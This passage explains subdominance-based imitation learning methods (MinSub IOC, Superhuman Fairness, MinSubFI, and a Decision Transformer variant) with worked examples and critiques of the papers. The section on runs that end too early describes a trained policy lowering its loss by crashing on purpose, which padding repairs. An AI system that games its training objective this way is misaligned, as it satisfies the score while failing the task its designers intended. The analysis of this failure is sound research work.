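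and the right-hand side is sum-aggregated subdominance without the margin. The proof is short. The adversary puts a weight of zero on every feature where the imitator is ahead and the full $\alpha_k$ on every feature where it is behind. Take the earlier pair of landings, with distance and rotation totals of (40, 10) for the pilot and (5, 11) for the imitator. With both slopes at 1, the adversary disregards the 35 units of distance and charges for the one unit of rotation. The worst case is 1.

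Syed and Schapire's game also has such an adversary, but it picks one set of weights for the average of all demonstrations. Here the adversary picks new weights for each demonstration, which suits demonstrators whose priorities change. The slopes then act as caps on how much a demonstrator could care about each feature. This interpretation is sound when a designer sets the caps. It is weaker when training sets them, as in the methods below, because caps chosen to lower the loss don't measure how much anyone cares about a feature.

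The other identity splits up the distance between two trajectories. Let $\mathrm{subopt}_\alpha(\tilde\xi,\xi)=\sum_k\alpha_k(f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi))$ be the demonstration's *suboptimality*, the amount by which it costs more than the imitator's trajectory when the slopes serve as weights. Then

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\big|f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big| = \mathrm{subopt}_\alpha(\tilde\xi,\xi)+2\sum_k \alpha_k\big[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)\big]_+ .$$

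In the landing example, the distance on the left is 35 + 1 = 36. The demonstration's suboptimality is 35 − 1 = 34 and twice the subdominance is 2, which add up to the same 36.

Ziebart and colleagues use this identity to justify their loss. A method that makes the imitator resemble the demonstrations tries to shrink the whole distance, and much of inverse reinforcement learning works on the suboptimality term. But if the demonstrations vary in quality, some must be suboptimal, and there is no reason to want that term to be small. Removing it from the distance leaves subdominance. The identity is exact, but it shows only that subdominance excludes a term nobody should want to minimise, not that it is the best loss to use.

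### Learning cost weights with MinSub IOC

The 2022 method, minimally subdominant inverse optimal control or MinSub IOC, does not train a policy directly. It learns cost weights $w$, and the imitator's behaviour in a task is the trajectory $\xi^*(w)$ with the lowest cost under those weights. For $N$ demonstrations the objective is

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{subdom}_\alpha\big(\xi^*(w),\tilde\xi_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 .$$

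The weights determine the imitator's behaviour, which the loss scores using the slopes. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the slopes small and so the margins wide. When some trajectory can dominate every demonstration, this term selects a solution that does so by a wide margin.

Training repeats four steps on small batches of demonstrations:

1. Solve the task for the current weights, with optimal control or reinforcement learning, to obtain $\xi^*(w)$.
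2. For each feature, find the support demonstrations.
3. For each support demonstration, change the slope by $\alpha_k \leftarrow \alpha_k \exp\big(\eta\,(f_k(\tilde\xi)-f_k(\xi^*)-\lambda\alpha_k)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. Apart from the $\lambda$ term, the slope rises if the imitator beats that demonstration on the feature and falls if it loses.
4. For each support demonstration, change the weight by $w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp(\eta\,\alpha_k)$.

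The last update only ever raises weights, but only their ratios matter, since doubling every weight leaves the best trajectory unchanged. A feature with many support demonstrations and a steep slope gains weight relative to the rest, so the next round's trajectory does better on it at the expense of other features. The update is a shortcut, because an exact gradient would account for how changing one weight alters every feature of the best trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues say that one can compute this effect analytically for some problems or estimate it by solving the task again with slightly different weights.

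The result is a cost function, so the imitator can plan for starting points and goals that no demonstration covered, but every round requires solving an optimal control problem. Shah and colleagues' 2025 method avoids that step by training the policy directly.

### How the slopes choose the margin

Since the slopes are part of the minimisation, the algorithm chooses how demanding its own test is. *Superhuman Fairness* gives an exact rule for a single feature, ignoring the penalty on slopes. Sort the demonstrations from best to worst and find the smallest number $m$ for which the average of the best $m$ totals is at least the imitator's total. The optimal slope puts the edge of the margin exactly at demonstration number $m$:

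$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{f_k(\tilde\xi_{(m)})-f_k(\xi)} .$$

If the demonstrations cost 2, 4 and 12 and the imitator costs 5, the average costs of the best one, two and three demonstrations are 2, 3 and 6. So $m$ is 3, the slope is 1/7, and the average subdominance is 6/7. If the imitator's cost falls to 3, $m$ drops to 2, the slope rises to 1, and the average subdominance falls to 2/3.

The proof of the rule shows that an imitator that equals the average of the best $j$ of the $N$ demonstrations on a feature has an average subdominance of $j/N$ on it. The average subdominance is therefore 1 for an imitator that matches the overall average, and one half for one that matches the average of the best half. With the slopes free, minimising subdominance on one feature amounts to feature matching against a smaller and smaller set of the best demonstrations.

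This qualifies the claim that poor demonstrations don't matter. Suppose the worst demonstration has a cost of 30 instead of 12. For the imitator with a cost of 5, the optimal slope falls from 1/7 to 1/25 and the average subdominance from 0.86 to 0.72. The worse demonstration makes the same behaviour look better and weakens the push to improve. For the imitator with a cost of 3, the change makes no difference. With learned slopes, then, a bad demonstration stops mattering only once the imitator is at least as good as the average of the better demonstrations.

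Starting out below average is a more serious problem for an imitator. If its total on a feature is higher than the demonstrations' average, the best slope is zero, so the loss on that feature is 1 whatever the imitator does, and the gradient disappears. Ziebart and colleagues built the constant 1 into the hinge so that zero slopes would not earn a perfect score, as zero weights do in older forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues point out that $\alpha=0$ is still a degenerate local optimum. The optimal slopes are not degenerate, they note, for a policy at least as good as the demonstrations' average, and they suggest starting from a policy trained by other means or keeping the slopes above zero. By the rule above, though, zero ties with a range of positive slopes when the policy exactly equals the average.

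### A conflict between two demonstrations

The effect of learned slopes is easiest to see when no available trajectory does at least as well as every demonstration on every feature. Suppose one demonstration has feature totals (1, 4), another has (4, 1), and the imitator must choose between (2, 2) and (1, 3).

With both slopes at 1 and the sum aggregation, the compromise (2, 2) has a loss of 2 against (1, 4), all from the first feature, and a loss of 2 against (4, 1), all from the second, so its average loss is 2. The trajectory (1, 3) has a loss of 1 against (1, 4), because it only ties on the first feature, and a loss of 3 against (4, 1), so its average is also 2. The averages are equal even though (1, 3) dominates (1, 4) and (2, 2) dominates neither demonstration.

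Optimising the slopes does not break the tie. For (2, 2) the best slope is 1/2 on both features, which gives a loss of 1.5 against each demonstration. For (1, 3), any slope of 1/3 or more is optimal on the first feature. On the second feature the imitator's total of 3 is above the average of 2.5, so the best slope is zero. The losses are 2 and 1, and the average is again 1.5. Three more trajectories fill in the picture:

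| Imitator's totals | Demonstrations dominated | Average loss, slopes of 1 | Average loss, optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 of 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, 3) | 1 of 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (1, 4), a copy | 1 of 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (2.5, 2.5), the midpoint | 0 of 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| (0.9, 3) | 1 of 2 | 1.95 | 1 |

The tie depends on exact equality on the first feature. An imitator at (0.9, 3) beats both demonstrations on that feature, so a steep slope brings the loss there to zero, and the average drops to 1. A penalty on the slopes would make this change more gradual.

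Optimised slopes also give (1, 3) and the plain copy (1, 4) the same score, although (1, 3) is strictly better. Once the imitator is worse than average on the second feature, that feature's slope is zero, so improving from 4 to 3 does not change the score.

In the two columns of losses, the midpoint scores better than a copy of either demonstration when the slopes are fixed, but worse when they are optimised. Training with optimised slopes could therefore end up copying one demonstrator and disregarding the other, and which one it copied could depend on where it started. The midpoint's score with optimised slopes also contradicts a claim in *Superhuman Fairness*. The paper's proof correctly shows that the optimised loss on one feature never falls as the feature rises, but then concludes that the sum over features is *quasiconvex*, which would mean that no point on the line between two trajectories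 scores worse than both ends. Here both ends score 1.5 and the midpoint scores 2. The proof of the paper's generalisation bound relies on the quasiconvexity claim.

None of this determines which trajectory the demonstrators would accept, since that depends on how lenient their standards are. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue that matching or exceeding demonstrators in expectation does not produce imitators that support qualitatively different demonstrations. They aim instead for stochastic dominance over the demonstrations' distribution of rewards, for a range of reward functions. In its usual form, stochastic dominance means reaching every level of reward at least as often as the demonstrations do, so it compares whole distributions of behaviour.

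### What the Fisher-consistency theorem assumes

A surrogate loss is worth minimising if, with enough data and flexibility, its minimum is also the best solution to the original problem, a property statisticians call *Fisher consistency*. Some related methods lack this property, including maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), which also learns costs with a margin. Ziebart and colleagues consider a choice among three actions that demonstrators take 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Giving all three actions a cost of zero minimises the objective of maximum margin planning, but these equal costs don't make a planner favour the most common action.

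Ziebart and colleagues prove that minimising the max-aggregated subdominance also maximises the rate at which the imitator dominates a demonstration. The proof assumes that the learner trains on the whole population of demonstrations and can replace each feature $f_k$ with any strictly increasing function of it, $\phi_k(f_k)$.

In the proof, $\phi_k$ can stretch the gap wherever the imitator is ahead until it exceeds the margin and the loss is zero, and squeeze the gap wherever the imitator is behind until the loss is barely above 1. Each demonstration then contributes 0 if the imitator dominates it and about 1 if it doesn't, so the average loss is about the share of demonstrations that the imitator doesn't dominate.

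The slopes in MinSub IOC can't do this, because a slope stretches every gap on a feature by the same factor. In the example above, (0.9, 3) dominates one demonstration and (2, 2) dominates none. With the max aggregation, free rescaling reflects this difference by giving them losses of about 1/2 and 1. With slopes alone, the lowest loss for both is 1. A steep slope on the second feature would reward the imitator for getting 3 where a demonstration got 4, but it would also magnify the loss against the demonstration that got 1.

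The proof also assumes that the imitator never exactly ties with a demonstration on a feature, and that the optimisation finds the true minimum, including the best trajectory for the rescaled costs. Ziebart and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that numerical optimisers and noisy people rarely produce exact ties. With the sum aggregation, the theorem instead concludes that the learner maximises the sum, over features, of the chance of being at least as good on that feature. An imitator that is ahead on speed in one half of the demonstrations and ahead on smoothness in the other half has the same total as an imitator that is ahead on both in the same half, but the first dominates none of them. The experiments that follow use the sum.

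### The cursor-pointing study

Ziebart and colleagues tested MinSub IOC on recordings of people moving a cursor to a target. Twenty people without motor impairments each completed 300 tasks. Each target was a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The software recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. A random split put 200 tasks in the training set and 100 in the test set.

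The six cost features were sums over time of squared position, squared velocity and squared acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it. Before training, the researchers removed isolated jumps, some to the corner of the display, and repeated positions at the start and end of a recording. They note that a cleaned recording always dominated its raw version. Such noise makes a demonstration easier to beat, so it has little effect on subdominance, but it distorts methods that try to explain every recording.

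The comparison method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It learned cost weights from the same data, and the researchers used the single best trajectory for those weights. MinSub IOC, using sum-aggregated relative subdominance, produced trajectories that dominated 78% of the held-out demonstrations, compared with 50% for maximum entropy.

The learned weights may explain the difference. People wander off the straight line to the target, so a trajectory computed with any positive weight on sideways position dominates all of theirs on the sideways features. MinSub IOC therefore left those weights very small. It also gave little weight to acceleration along the line, since a trajectory that does well on squared velocity usually does well on acceleration too. The only real trade-off left was between getting close to the target soon and moving gently. Maximum entropy instead fitted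 the variation in every feature, including the sideways ones, and put a large weight on acceleration.

Maximum entropy's weights make its average behaviour match the demonstrations, but the trajectory used was the best one under those weights, which need not match them. When the researchers scored both methods' trajectories with maximum entropy's weights, MinSub IOC's trajectory was closer to the demonstrations on subdominance, suboptimality and the total distance between features.

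To test whether removing bad demonstrations would work as well as MinSub IOC, the researchers deleted growing shares of the slowest movements from the training set. Maximum entropy improved, most sharply when the very slowest were removed, and reached 72% at best. MinSub IOC slowly got worse because the deletions removed support demonstrations that resembled those in the test set, and it fell behind maximum entropy once 70% or more of the training data was gone. When the researchers also deleted the slowest movements from the test set, MinSub IOC stayed ahead at every level of deletion, and maximum entropy never reached the 78% that MinSub IOC achieved on the full data. The time taken is a good guide to quality in this task, but harder tasks may have no such guide, which favours MinSub IOC because it doesn't need one.

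The researchers also trained each method on single tasks and compared the results with those from training on all 200. The single-task results were worse by an average of 1.03% for MinSub IOC and 3.68% for maximum entropy. Each percentage is measured with that method's own learned cost function, so the two are not on a common scale.

The demonstrations here come from people, which Ziebart and colleagues say is rare in work on demonstrations of varying quality. But the imitator has an advantage over a person using a mouse, because it has perfect motor control and an exact model of how the cursor moves. The 78% is also a rate of guaranteed acceptance under six chosen features, and nobody asked the twenty participants whether they would have been content with the computed movements.

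### Decisions in place of trajectories

*Superhuman Fairness* applies the same loss to a problem without states or motion. A demonstration is a set of yes-or-no decisions about many people. The four cost features are the share of wrong predictions and three gaps between two demographic groups. The *demographic parity* gap is the difference in how often each group gets a positive decision. The *equalised odds* gap is the larger of the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates. The *predictive rate parity* gap measures how much the groups differ in how often the true outcome was positive among people who received the same decision.

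Earlier results show that decisions generally can't close several such gaps at once, so people usually pick a trade-off. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart argue that those with a stake in the decisions will disagree about which trade-off is right. If a classifier dominates a past set of decisions on all four measures, everyone whose objections rise with those measures should prefer it, whatever their priorities. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which they train by sampling decisions from it and making those with lower subdominance more likely.

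One data set, Adult, has 45,222 census records, and the task is to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the group. The other, COMPAS, has 6,172 records, and the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with race as the group. No human made the demonstrated decisions. The researchers produced 50 demonstrations per data set by running an existing fairness-aware algorithm on random halves of the training records, with or without flipping 20% of the outcomes and group labels. The share of demonstrations that each method beat on all four measures was as follows:

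| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance minimisation | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Joint optimisation of three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing for demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing for equalised odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Robust log-loss method, either constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

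The 96% can't be quite right, because the classifier can't win on all four measures more often than on one of them, and a separate table in the paper shows it ahead on demographic parity in only 94% of cases. With 50 demonstrations, the discrepancy is one case. If the figures for the separate measures are correct, the rate for all four together is between 92% and 94%, still far above the nearest rival's 42%.

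Other features of the set-up make the results look better than they would against real decision-makers. Each demonstration came from an algorithm trained on half as many records as the methods in the table. The study tests on held-out records but does not describe holding out any demonstrations. On COMPAS without noise, two older methods also reached 100%, so those demonstrations were easy to beat. Adding a little noise to the demonstrations raised the new classifier's rate to 100%, as expected, since worse demonstrators are easier to dominate. A high rate of guaranteed acceptance can therefore result from a good imitator or from poor demonstrations.

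The learned slopes behave as the theory predicts. On the Adult dataset without noise, they were 62.6 for prediction error and 35.9 for demographic parity, but only 6.5 for equalised odds and 5.0 for predictive rate parity. The corresponding margins are about 0.016, 0.028, 0.15 and 0.20. The algorithm that produced the demonstrations had aimed at low error and demographic parity, so there was little room to beat it on those two measures and plenty on the others.

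Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart add that if people can agree on a trade-off, a classifier designed for it should do better than theirs. They also assume that the past decisions were noisy but well-intentioned. If the decision-makers were unfair on purpose, a classifier could beat them on every measure and still not be fair enough.

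## Training a policy to be acceptable

MinSub IOC has to solve an optimal control problem in every round, which Shah and colleagues consider impractical for many realistic tasks. It can also produce only behaviour that is optimal under some weighting of the features, so the learned cost function becomes a bottleneck. The classifier in *Superhuman Fairness* avoids both problems, because its training samples decisions and makes the better ones more likely. Shah and colleagues do the same with whole trajectories. Their method, Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation or MinSubFI, trains a neural network $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, on the objective

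$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\Xi)\big]+\frac{\lambda_\alpha}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert+\frac{\lambda_\theta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert .$$

Here $\tilde\Xi$ is the set of demonstrations of a task, and $\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\Xi)$ is the average subdominance of one trajectory against all of them. If there are several tasks, each counts in proportion to its number of demonstrations. The last two terms keep the slopes and the network's parameters small.

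### One round of training

Each round of the online algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the current policy several times on each task. Each run is a *rollout*.
2. Add up the cost features along each rollout.
3. For each feature, set the hinge slope and find the support demonstrations, the ones that the rollout does not yet beat by the full margin.
4. Compute the rollout's average subdominance and use its negative as the reward.
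5. Update the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The update works because of an identity that underlies most such algorithms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\Xi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\Xi)\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big].$$

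A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the world's transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient doesn't include the transition probabilities. The learner can therefore train by acting in the world and measuring the features, without a model of the world. Moving $\theta$ against this gradient makes the actions in rollouts with high subdominance less likely.

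Shah and colleagues set the slopes with the rule from *Superhuman Fairness*, which puts the edge of the margin at one particular demonstration, but they first add a penalty $\lambda$ to the imitator's total, which can only widen the margin. The objective above has one set of slopes for the whole policy, but the algorithm as written finds slopes for each rollout, and this can change the result. Suppose the three demonstrations have totals of 2, 4 and 12, and a policy has a total of 2 on half of its runs and 10 on the other half. With one shared slope and no penalty, the lowest possible average subdominance is 1, the same as for a policy whose total is always 6. With separate slopes, the policy gets credit for its good runs, because their subdominance is 1/3 while that of the bad runs is 1, which gives an average of 2/3. Their software recalculates the slopes only periodically during training,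 so its behaviour may fall somewhere in between.

Sampling also reduces the problem of zero slopes. A rollout that is worse than the demonstrations' average on a feature gets a slope of zero and a loss of 1 for that feature, however bad it is. But the policy can still learn from comparing it with other rollouts. In the example, the actions that led to the cost of 10 become less likely because the other rollouts scored 1/3. Training gets stuck only when every rollout is worse than the demonstrations' average on every feature, since they then all have the same loss.

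In the authors' implementation, one piece of code computes the cost features and another replaces the environment's reward with negative subdominance. Training on the lunar lander for nine million simulation steps takes about two hours on a desktop computer.

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues replace the cost features with all their pairwise products, including squares, so four features become 16, of which 10 are distinct. If the learner multiplies the features at each step and then sums the results, these products also measure whether faults occur together. A lander that is fast and tilted at the same moment has a higher summed product than one that is fast early and tilted late. The new features can therefore change which trajectories dominate others. Suppose a demonstration has feature values (2, 0) at one step and (0, 2) at the next, while the imitator has (1, 1) and then (0,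 0). The imitator has lower totals on both original features, but its summed product is 1 and the demonstration's is 0.

### What each step contributes

Subdominance is a score for a whole run. A landing can last hundreds of steps, and one bad score does not show which actions caused it. Reinforcement learning calls this the problem of credit assignment. Shah and colleagues address it by splitting the score across the states of the rollout:

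$$\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\Xi)=\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\sum_k\left(\frac{C_k}{|\xi|}+C_k\,\alpha_k f_k(s_t)-\frac{\alpha_k F_k}{|\xi|\,|\tilde\Xi|}\right).$$

$C_k$ is the share of demonstrations that are support demonstrations for feature $k$, and $F_k$ is the sum of their totals on that feature. $|\xi|$ is the number of states in the rollout and $|\tilde\Xi|$ the number of demonstrations. The middle term assigns each state its own cost. The other two terms spread the hinge's constant and the demonstrations' totals evenly over the rollout. A similar formula for relative subdominance divides by each support demonstration's total.

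Suppose the rollout has five steps with costs of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 5, and the slope is 0.5. The demonstrations with costs of 2 and 4 are support demonstrations, so $C$ is 2/3 and $F$ is 6. A step with cost $f$ then contributes $f/3-1/15$. The first step contributes 0.93 and each of the others contributes 0.1, for a total of 1.33, which is the average subdominance.

An action cannot affect what happened before it, so the learner can judge each action by the contributions that come after it. With the split, the large penalty from the first step of this rollout does not count against the last action. But the learner can calculate the contributions only after the run ends, because they depend on the run's length and support demonstrations. The same state can also receive different rewards in different runs, whereas most reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the reward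 depends only on the current state and action.

Splitting the negative subdominance over the run may not matter much. Shah and colleagues report that giving all of it as a single reward at the end works equally well, though they give no figures for the comparison. This simpler version treats every action in the run as equally responsible for the result, except for adjustments based on PPO's estimate of how well the run was likely to go from each state. That may be enough in short simulated tasks, but learning would probably be harder in tasks with thousands of steps.

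### How far this leaves return behind

MinSubFI still maximises an expected return, since the negative subdominance of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. It even contains a set of cost weights. As long as the slopes and the support demonstrations stay the same, the only part of the loss that depends on the rollout is

$$\sum_k C_k\,\alpha_k\,f_k(\xi),$$

which is a linear cost with weight $C_k\alpha_k$ on feature $k$. Suppose the slopes are 0.5 for distance and 2 for rotation, and 80% of the demonstrations are support demonstrations for distance but only 10% for rotation. The lander then trains as if distance had a weight of 0.4 and rotation a weight of 0.2. If it later beats every demonstration on distance by the full margin, the weight on distance falls to zero.

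Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, these weights do not estimate what the demonstrator wants. They change as the imitator improves, and they differ between tasks because the demonstrations differ. Shah and colleagues can therefore claim to learn context-sensitive policies without learning a context-sensitive cost function.

The reward also has a ceiling. Once a rollout beats every demonstration by the full margin on every feature, its subdominance is zero and its reward can't rise further. T-REX's learned reward has no such limit, so training can keep raising the policy's score far outside the demonstrations. But when demonstrations conflict, there may be no policy that reaches MinSubFI's ceiling, and training keeps optimising towards it. Simon's house seller satisfices by stopping at the first acceptable offer. MinSubFI has to optimise even though the demonstrator satisfices, because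 the thresholds that would identify an acceptable policy are unknown.

MinSubFI, like return, also gives a policy no credit for variety. With the slopes fixed, the score of a policy that mixes two styles is the average of the two styles' scores, so a mixture never beats the better style. Suppose the demonstrations have feature totals (1, 4) and (4, 1), and the slopes are 1. A policy that copies each demonstration half of the time has an average subdominance of 3, because each copy is also compared with the other demonstration. The compromise (2, 2) scores 2, which is better. Farajzadeh and colleagues instead match the policy's samples to the demonstrations using optimal transport, which pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. If each copy were scored by subdominance against its own partner only, the mixture would also score 2, and the compromise would have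 no advantage.

### Runs that end too early

Because cost features are never negative, further steps can't lower a trajectory's totals. A policy can therefore lower its subdominance by ending the run early, even by crashing. In the earlier example from Shah and colleagues, where every state except success costs 10, the demonstration costs 40, a slow success 60 and a quick crash 30. With a slope of 0.1, the slow success has a subdominance of $0.1\times(60-40)+1=3$ and the crash $0.1\times(30-40)+1=0$, so training makes the crash more likely.

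The problem is likely in tasks where failure ends the run. In cart-pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. The cost features are the squared position and velocity of the cart and the squared angle and angular velocity of the pole, all summed over the run. None of these features measures the true reward, which is the number of steps before the pole falls. A run in which the pole falls within ten steps may have lower totals than one in which it sways gently for two hundred.

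Shah and colleagues repair the ordering by *padding*. They choose a horizon $h$, a number of steps that should be enough to complete the task, and a fixed cost for each missing step. Any trajectory shorter than $h$ then gets this cost for every step up to $h$, whether it ended in success or failure. In the example, let $h$ be seven states and the padding cost 10:

| Trajectory | States | Total | Padded total | Subdominance before | Subdominance after |
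|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 5 | 40 | 60 | – | – |
| Slow success | 7 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Quick crash | 3 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 2 |

The crash now scores worse than the success. The table applies the rule to the demonstration too, although the paper's wording is ambiguous on this point. If only the imitator's runs are padded, the success keeps its score of 3 and the crash rises to 4, so the crash still scores worse.

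With these numbers, padding removes the advantage of a fast success over a slow one, because every success within seven states totals 60 and every crash totals 70. A designer who cares about speed could pad only the failures, but would then have to tell the learner which runs failed. The padding cost also has to be large enough. At 7 per missing step, the crash would total 58, still less than the slow success's 60. Choosing the horizon and the padding cost takes knowledge of the task, including that stopping early is bad, so these choices amount to a small hand-written reward in a method meant to do without one.

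Shah and colleagues use padding when the features are misaligned with the task in this way and training starts from a random policy. A random policy crashes often, so it soon learns that crashing earns a better score. A policy that already lands when training starts has fewer chances to learn this, but crashing still scores better.

### Learning from recordings alone

That better starting point comes from an offline version of MinSubFI, which trains on the recordings without running the policy. It treats each demonstration as a rollout and compares it with all the demonstrations of the same task. With a slope of 0.5, demonstrations with costs of 2, 4 and 12 have average subdominances of 1/3, 1 and 4. The mean is about 1.8, so the first two are better than average and the third is worse. PPO therefore makes the actions in the first two more likely and those in the third less likely. The result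 resembles behavioural cloning that favours the better demonstrations, without anyone having to label them.

The recordings came from the demonstrator's policy and not from the one in training, so the algorithm has to correct for the difference. It multiplies the update from each demonstration by an *importance weight*,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde\xi)}{\tilde\pi(\tilde\xi)}=\prod_{(s,a)\in\tilde\xi}\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)},$$

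where $\tilde\pi$ is an estimate of the demonstrator's policy that the researchers obtain by behavioural cloning. A trajectory that the current policy would produce twice as often as the demonstrator counts double. The same weight enters the update of the slopes.

The published update rule multiplies by positive subdominance, which would make the worst demonstrations the most likely. The proof in the paper's appendix uses negative subdominance as the reward, so the sign in the rule is probably a misprint.

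Importance weights are unstable over long trajectories because each weight is a product of per-step probability ratios. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability 1% higher than the old one did, the weight after 200 steps is about 7. At 10% higher, it is about 190 million, and a single demonstration would outweigh the rest. The offline version also has no data on what happens when the policy leaves the recorded states, so its errors can compound as they do in cloning.

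These limits matter less if the offline policy is only a starting point for online training. Training it requires no simulator time, and if it is at least as good as the demonstrations' average, the optimal slopes need not be zero. Shah and colleagues compared starting from the offline policy with starting from a cloned policy, using the same five random seeds. The returns were similar, but starting from the offline policy led to a higher rate of guaranteed acceptance, so they did this in all their experiments.

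### Judging portions of a trajectory

A pilot may fly the best descent in the data set and then crash. The learner can easily outperform the demonstration as a whole, so the demonstration soon stops influencing training, and the learner loses that descent. Comparing *snippets*, or portions of trajectories, can recover it. This method also suits demonstrators who have aspirations for only part of a run, such as a pilot who wants the last 20 steps to be steady.

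In the main text, Shah and colleagues define snippet subdominance as the largest value over a set $\mathbb{S}$ of snippet pairs:

$$\mathrm{subdom}^{\mathrm{snip}}_\alpha(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\max_{(\xi_{sn},\tilde\xi_{sn})\in\mathbb{S}(\xi,\tilde\xi)}\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha(\xi_{sn},\tilde\xi_{sn}).$$

Taking the maximum focuses training on the portion where the imitator falls furthest short. The result depends on which pairs of snippets are in $\mathbb{S}$. Ideally both snippets in a pair would start in the same state, but a rollout and a demonstration may share only their first state. The algorithm therefore picks a random state from a demonstration, starts the imitator there, and lets it run for 10% to 25% of the maximum trajectory length. It then compares this run with what the demonstrator did from the same state. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start from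 any recorded state, which a physical robot can seldom do.

Shah and colleagues train one version with fixed snippet lengths and alignments, and another that chooses the alignment by optimisation. Their appendix describes cutting the demonstrator's and imitator's runs into $N$ equal snippets each and computing the subdominance of all $N^2$ pairs. For each of the demonstrator's snippets, they keep the imitator's snippet with the smallest subdominance, then take the largest of these minima. This max-min rule measures how close the imitator comes, anywhere in its run, to the part of the demonstration that is hardest to match.

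This rule tolerates differences in timing, but it can miss the faults that snippets are meant to expose. In the earlier example, the demonstration costs 5 in each half, while the imitator costs 1 in the first half and 8 in the second. With a slope of 0.5, comparing whole trajectories gives a subdominance of 0.5. Comparing corresponding halves gives 0 and 2.5, so the maximum, 2.5, reflects the bad second half. Under the max-min rule, the imitator's low-cost first half is the best match for both halves of the demonstration, so the subdominance is zero, even though a demonstrator who requires the second half to cost less than 6 would reject the run.

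Taking the plain maximum over all $N^2$ pairs would instead be too strict. If a demonstration has a cost of 2 in its first half and 8 in its second, an exact copy would have a subdominance of 4, because its second half would be compared with the demonstration's first half. Fixed alignment avoids both problems, as long as the two runs proceed at about the same pace.

The appendix also describes successive snippets as all starting at the same state and ending at successively later steps, which conflicts with its description of them as non-overlapping. If they did overlap this way, the imitator's shortest snippet would always have the lowest totals and would win every comparison under the max-min rule.

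### Learning the cost features

Designing cost features takes work, and the early-ending failure shows what happens when they leave something out. Shah and colleagues therefore also propose learning them. A small neural network $f_\psi$, with two hidden layers of eight units, converts each state into three non-negative numbers, which serve as the cost features. It trains on pairs of demonstrations in which one is preferred to the other. For a pair where $\tilde\xi_j$ is preferred to $\tilde\xi_i$, the loss is

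$$-\log\frac{e^{c_{i,j}}}{e^{c_{i,j}}+e^{c_{j,i}}},\qquad c_{i,j}=\mathrm{subdom}_\alpha\big(f_\psi(\tilde\xi_i),f_\psi(\tilde\xi_j)\big).$$

The loss is small when the worse demonstration is much further from dominating the better one than the better one is from dominating the worse. If the worse demonstration has a subdominance of 4 and the better one has a subdominance of 1, the model gives the stated preference a probability of 95%. T-REX uses the same form of loss but compares two total rewards. Using several features can in principle represent conflicting goals, such as speed and smoothness, which a single reward would have to merge.

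The preferences come from labelling each demonstration as acceptable or not, whereas the T-REX runs in the same experiments use four levels of quality. A hundred labels yield 2,500 preference pairs if half are favourable. This labelling takes less work than a full ranking, but it brings back the annotation the method was designed to avoid. Shah and colleagues leave the problem of learning features without such annotation to future work.

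Two-level labels also provide little information about conflicting goals. A single number that is low for acceptable demonstrations and high for the others already explains every pair, so the labels don't require the three features to capture different things. The acceptance guarantee also assumes that demonstrators accept their own demonstrations, but some demonstrations here are labelled "not acceptable". Both can hold if someone other than the demonstrator assigns the labels, although the features then reflect that person's standard.

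### A transformer trained on subdominance

The offline approach also works with a different kind of policy. *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer* (Shah and Ziebart, 2024) combines subdominance with the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method that treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. A Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the states and actions so far and the return still to come. Once it has been trained on recordings of mixed quality, a user can specify a high return, and it predicts actions like those that led to high returns in the recordings.

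The original method needs the true reward to calculate those returns. Shah and Ziebart replace it with a reward that is zero until the last step, where it equals the recording's negative subdominance against the whole data set. The return still to come is therefore the same at every step and scores the recording as a whole. This avoids the credit assignment problem, but the transformer gets no information about which parts of a recording were good.

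Their formula minimises subdominance over both the slopes $\alpha$ and the hinge constants $\beta$, requiring only that neither is negative. Taken literally, this gives every recording a perfect score, because setting both to zero makes the loss zero. Ziebart and colleagues had avoided this by fixing $\beta$ at 1, and a working version of the transformer needs a similar restriction.

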